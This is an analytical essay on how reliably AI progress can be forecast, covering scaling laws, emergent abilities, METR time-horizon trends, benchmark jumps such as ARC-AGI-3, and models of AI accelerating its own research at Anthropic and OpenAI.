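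Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that almost any list of ten steps will produce a low number. Even if every step had an 80 per cent chance, the combined probability would be only 11 per cent. Such a calculation goes wrong if it overlooks a route that avoids one of the steps, or if it treats steps as independent when success in one makes the others easier. They think they have avoided both errors by describing the steps in general terms and adjusting the probabilities. But they also agree, citing Gwern's essay, that high confidence about uninvented technology is unwise, and their estimate of 0.4 per cent is very confident.

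Optimists about nuclear energy were also wrong. A 1967 forecast, quoted by Open Philanthropy, put installed power in the European Economic Community at 3,700 megawatts in 1970 and 370,000 in 2000. The starting figure is so small that it can only refer to nuclear power. In 2000 the whole European Union, which by then had many more members, had roughly 125,000 megawatts of nuclear power. Unlike Rutherford, who had overlooked a way to release nuclear energy, these forecasters missed the costs and opposition that reactors would meet once people started building them.

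In 2016 Ford and other manufacturers promised driverless cars by 2021, at least within a limited area. Their prototypes already handled ordinary traffic, but rare situations remained an obstacle, and engineers couldn't tell how many were left. Finding a failure that occurs once in a million miles takes about a thousand times as much driving as finding one that occurs once in a thousand miles, so progress seems to slow when the car looks almost finished.

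Allyn-Feuer predicted in 2016 that these rare situations would keep such cars from being on the market, or close to it, by 2021, and he considers himself right. Someone judging the manufacturers leniently might disagree, because in October 2020 Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona. Ford closed its driverless-car project in 2022. By 2025 Waymo was carrying passengers in several American cities, but most people still could not buy or hire a driverless car.

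## Artificial intelligence as a current test

Forecasters who made predictions about driverless cars in 2016 had to wait five years to find out whether they were right. Researchers publish new measurements of AI models every few weeks, so they can find out much sooner whether aggregate results stay regular even when individual results are surprising. They can also see whether a trend continues once AI starts doing some of the research that improves it.

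### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Engineers train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. The training loss measures how bad its predictions are. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of exp(−2), or about 14 per cent. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as engineers use bigger models, more text and more computing power. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a more accurate curve, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, in 2022:

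L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28.

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The computing power needed is proportional to N × D.

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 2.18 | 11% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 14% |
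| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 16% |

The model in each row needs 100 times as much computing power as the one above, and its loss is half as far from the floor of 1.69. The floor, like the ceiling of an S-curve, is hard to estimate. When Tamay Besiroglu and three co-authors refitted the data in 2024, they estimated the floor at 1.82, which is higher than the loss the original formula gives for the largest model in the table.

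The curves are accurate enough for planning within the range of the data. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power.

But nobody can tell from the loss what a model will be able to do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. This definition is narrower than the general sense of emergence. For example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit sums right, but the version with 13 billion parameters did markedly better.

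Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and scores one point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its expected score is p¹⁰.

| Tokens right | Answers right |
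|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady progress in predicting individual tokens then looks like long failure followed by sudden success. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its score rose smoothly. They also found that over 92 per cent of the apparently emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two marking rules.

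This explains the jumps, but they still matter in practice because an accountant cannot use a sum with one wrong digit. A forecaster who knew p could predict the jump, but for a task such as repairing a large program, nobody knows what to measure as p. Later work has not solved this problem. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho found that performance on a task followed a simple trend in only 39 per cent of the cases they examined.

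### A steady index and a sudden score

Progress averaged over many tasks has been more regular. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines scores on dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single Capabilities Index. Epoch assumes that a model's score on each benchmark rises along an S-curve as the model's general capability passes the benchmark's difficulty, then estimates the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores. The highest score on the index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024.

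Part of this rise follows from growth in computing power and better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a slope of about 6.5 index points per unit of the natural logarithm of computing power, or 15 points for every tenfold increase. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and on one estimate better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Together, these increase effective compute 12- to 15-fold a year, which should add 16 to 18 points. The agreement with the actual figure is partly luck, because another estimate puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year, which would give about 25 points.

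The trend has also changed once already. Before April 2024 the index rose about half as fast, so a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been about 7 points too low a year later.

Scores on single benchmarks change much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules and goals the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's Standard harness, the common software it uses to connect different models to the puzzles. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a second harness that used OpenAI's own method of managing the model's memory. A forecast of an ARC-AGI-3 score therefore has to specify the harness.

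A jump like this is compatible with steady growth in the index. At 15 points a year, the index rises by about 7.5 points in six months. If the benchmark follows an S-curve and starts at 0.5 per cent, the new score depends on how steep the curve is:

| Steepness, per index point | Score after 7.5 points |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% |
| 0.4 | 9% |
| 0.8 | 67% |

In March nobody could have estimated the steepness from scores near zero. Even a forecaster who knew the index exactly would have had no good way to choose between forecasts of 2 and 67 per cent.

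### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, an American non-profit organization that evaluates AI models, measures progress in units that are easier to interpret. It times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and fits a curve showing how each model's chance of success changes as the tasks get longer. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the curve gives it an even chance of success. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though it may work faster or slower than the person and may fail at some shorter tasks.

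In January 2026 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. To extend the trend from there, a forecaster has to choose which past years to fit, and the choice makes an enormous difference:

| Data since | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 207 days | 18 hours | 61 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 254 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 91 hours | 1,570 hours |

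The last figure is about nine months of full-time work, compared with a week and a half in the top row. All three forecasts start from the same model and assume exponential growth. They differ by more than the usual growth of errors in a trend forecast would explain, because the forecasters disagree about which trend applies.

METR's measurements soon became too uncertain to show which trend was right. In May 2026 it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that it could not reliably measure anything longer with its existing tasks. It also said its June 2026 figures were not robust. The slowest trend looks too slow, since it would not have reached 18 hours until late in the year, but a lower bound cannot show which of the faster trends is right.

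Doubling the time a task takes humans also does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-examined METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that it does, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the doublings in METR's record required less improvement than others, which is a reason to distrust any forecast that treats them all as equal.

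METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did less well on tasks that depend on judgment. When METR's staff asked the models to design new evaluations for AI, they didn't consider any of the designs useful. Companies can train a model intensively on problems whose answers a computer can check, as in coding and mathematics, but not as easily on choosing a research direction. A steady trend in coding tasks may therefore be a poor guide to AI's progress in research as a whole.

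### Forecasts that missed in both directions

A panel of experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected AI to score 14 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, but it scored 33 per cent. A large error in the score forecast for a given date can correspond to a small error in when AI will reach that score. On an S-curve with a steepness of 0.4 per index point, going from 14 to 33 per cent takes about 3 index points, or two months of progress at the recent rate. With a steepness of 0.1, it takes nine months.

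Another forecast, for tasks that a model must answer without first writing out its reasoning, underestimated progress by years. The study Think Fast used data from 2019 to April 2026 to forecast that time horizons on these tasks could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. A few months later, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put Astra's horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. That estimate is uncertain because Astra solved nearly all of the test tasks, but even the low end of the paper's more confident range, 8 minutes to an hour, was ahead of the forecast for 2028.

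*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, by contrast overestimated the speed of progress at first. Their scenario describes AI companies automating their own research and producing superintelligence by the end of 2027. When the team graded the scenario in early 2026, they found that measurable progress had been roughly 65 per cent as fast as it described. An 18-month stretch of the scenario would take about 28 months at that pace.

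On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the expected date of the first general AI system has moved later even though benchmark scores have risen quickly. In December 2024 the median forecast was 2031, and in July 2026 it was October 2032, still more than six years away. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but the forecasters now consider their earlier date too early. The question's wording may explain part of the shift, because the system must also assemble a complicated model car, and progress in coding is only indirect evidence about robots.

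### When AI speeds up AI research

Trend forecasts assume that whatever drove past progress will keep working in the same way. AI that helps researchers build better AI could break this assumption, as Vinge expected. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a feedback loop. Better algorithms make more capable models, which add to research effort, which in turn produces better algorithms. They ask when the loop would cause self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if companies add no researchers or chips. In their model this happens if the product of three quantities is above 1:

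- **The return to research.** This is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
- **The response of research to capability.** This is the percentage by which research effort rises when a model gains one point on Epoch's index. There is almost no direct evidence for it.
- **The response of capability to better algorithms.** This is about 6.5, if better algorithms help as much as more computing power.

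The second quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so under this model Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the actual value from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. They assumed AI had given engineers little or no benefit when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded. This is below the threshold, even though the survey probably exaggerates the benefit. But the 9 per cent is an average, and the effect of each further point seems to be growing.

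Feedback below the threshold can still make progress much faster. With 9 per cent per point, the product is about 0.56. A 1 per cent improvement in algorithms then leads to a further 0.56 per cent, which leads to 0.32 per cent, and so on, for a total of 2.3 per cent. Algorithms could end up improving more than twice as fast as they would without the loop, and then stop accelerating. A doubling in the rate of progress is therefore not evidence that progress will keep speeding up.

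Several bottlenecks could weaken the loop. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and some better algorithms may help only very large models, which companies would still have to pay to train. AI may also find the easy improvements and then get stuck. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares this possibility to a robot that can pick only the low-hanging fruit. A METR test described in The Decoder is consistent with it. Human volunteers had made 82 successive improvements to a program that trains a small language model, making the training 33 times as fast. METR gave six AI models the improved program and up to $10,000 each to improve it further, and they made only small contributions.

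### What the companies measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now each produce eight times as many lines of code as before, a figure the company says almost certainly overstates their productivity. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February, though the company's own models made the ratings.

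Staff surveys give even larger estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort had actually doubled, it would have passed the 15 per cent threshold as long as the two models were less than five index points apart. But salaries are only part of the cost of research, and if labour accounts for a third of research effort, doubling it raises the total by 26 per cent. The models would then have to be less than two points apart.

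The answers may also be far too high. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. In a 2025 experiment, METR randomly chose which tasks experienced programmers could use AI on. The programmers thought AI had made them 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower. Today's models are much better, but that doesn't improve people's ability to judge their own speed.

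OpenAI's measure depends less on opinion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, succeed at real research tasks inside the company:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents succeeded more often at four- to eight-hour tasks in October than at two- to four-hour tasks in March. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. But their success rate varied widely by type of task, from 79 per cent at monitoring training runs to 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing code for running finished models.

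### A doubled pace at Anthropic

Outsiders had little chance to check such claims until METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data about unreleased models, among other sources. Since October 2025, the company's own version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. On that estimate, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI.

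Like the time-horizon forecasts, its result depends heavily on the choice of data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Some of the acceleration may therefore be Anthropic catching up with its rivals. Epoch's index, which follows the best public model from any company, was still rising by only about 14 points a year in early September. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, grants that the public models alone could support the view that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

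Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two more of METR's reservations. The index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, having changed its mind several times during the assessment.

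Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing exactly what caused the speedup would help others go faster too. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but the public has to rely on METR's judgment because other researchers can't reproduce the result.

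### Naam's reading

Ramez Naam thinks that forecasters have relied too much on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses internal records from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a real research task can be for AI to succeed at it 80 per cent of the time. His estimate is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, and the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too high.

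Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured. METR times skilled people who are new to the problem, and a specialist may need only a tenth as long. Adjusting for this would still leave a factor of three or four. The 80 per cent standard also contributes, because if a tenth of tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length, a model has to succeed at 89 per cent of the others to reach it. Naam's correction for such failures is uncertain, though he says it doesn't change his conclusions much.

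A constant gap would only delay the forecasts. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 15 months at the fastest of METR's rates and nearly three years at the slowest. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, citing OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon, which grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend. But this comparison covers only four months, and OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks rose substantially between March and October. Naam has a good case that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can reliably do at work today, but a much weaker one that real progress is slow.

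He also questions how much of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also spend on researchers, data and experiments.

### Forecasters change their minds

METR's report led several forecasters to revise their dates sharply. *Quickly, There's No Time*, another post on Mowshowitz's blog, quotes Lifland as saying he had moved his median date from about 2030 to 2027 for an AI that can do all AI research better than people. He and his colleagues calculated that, if METR was right, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario they had graded as too fast at the start of the year. Kokotajlo had put the chance of benchmark trends speeding up in this way at about 4 per cent.

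The two grades are compatible because the earlier one covered many measures of progress, while the later one covers AI's effect on research. But a forecast that moves three years mainly because of one report, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times around its central estimate, was weakly grounded in evidence both before and after the change. Lifland's new date also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development.

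Measurements of speed may not show in time whether the acceleration will sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the loop with an epidemic, which grows if each case leads to more than one new case and dies out if it leads to fewer. If a 1 per cent improvement leads to one 1.05 times as large in the next generation of models, and the same ratio holds after that, the first three improvements add up to 3.15 per cent. With a ratio of 0.95, they add up to 2.85 per cent. The first total would grow without limit and the second would never exceed 20 per cent, but the early difference is too small to detect with an index as uncertain as METR's.
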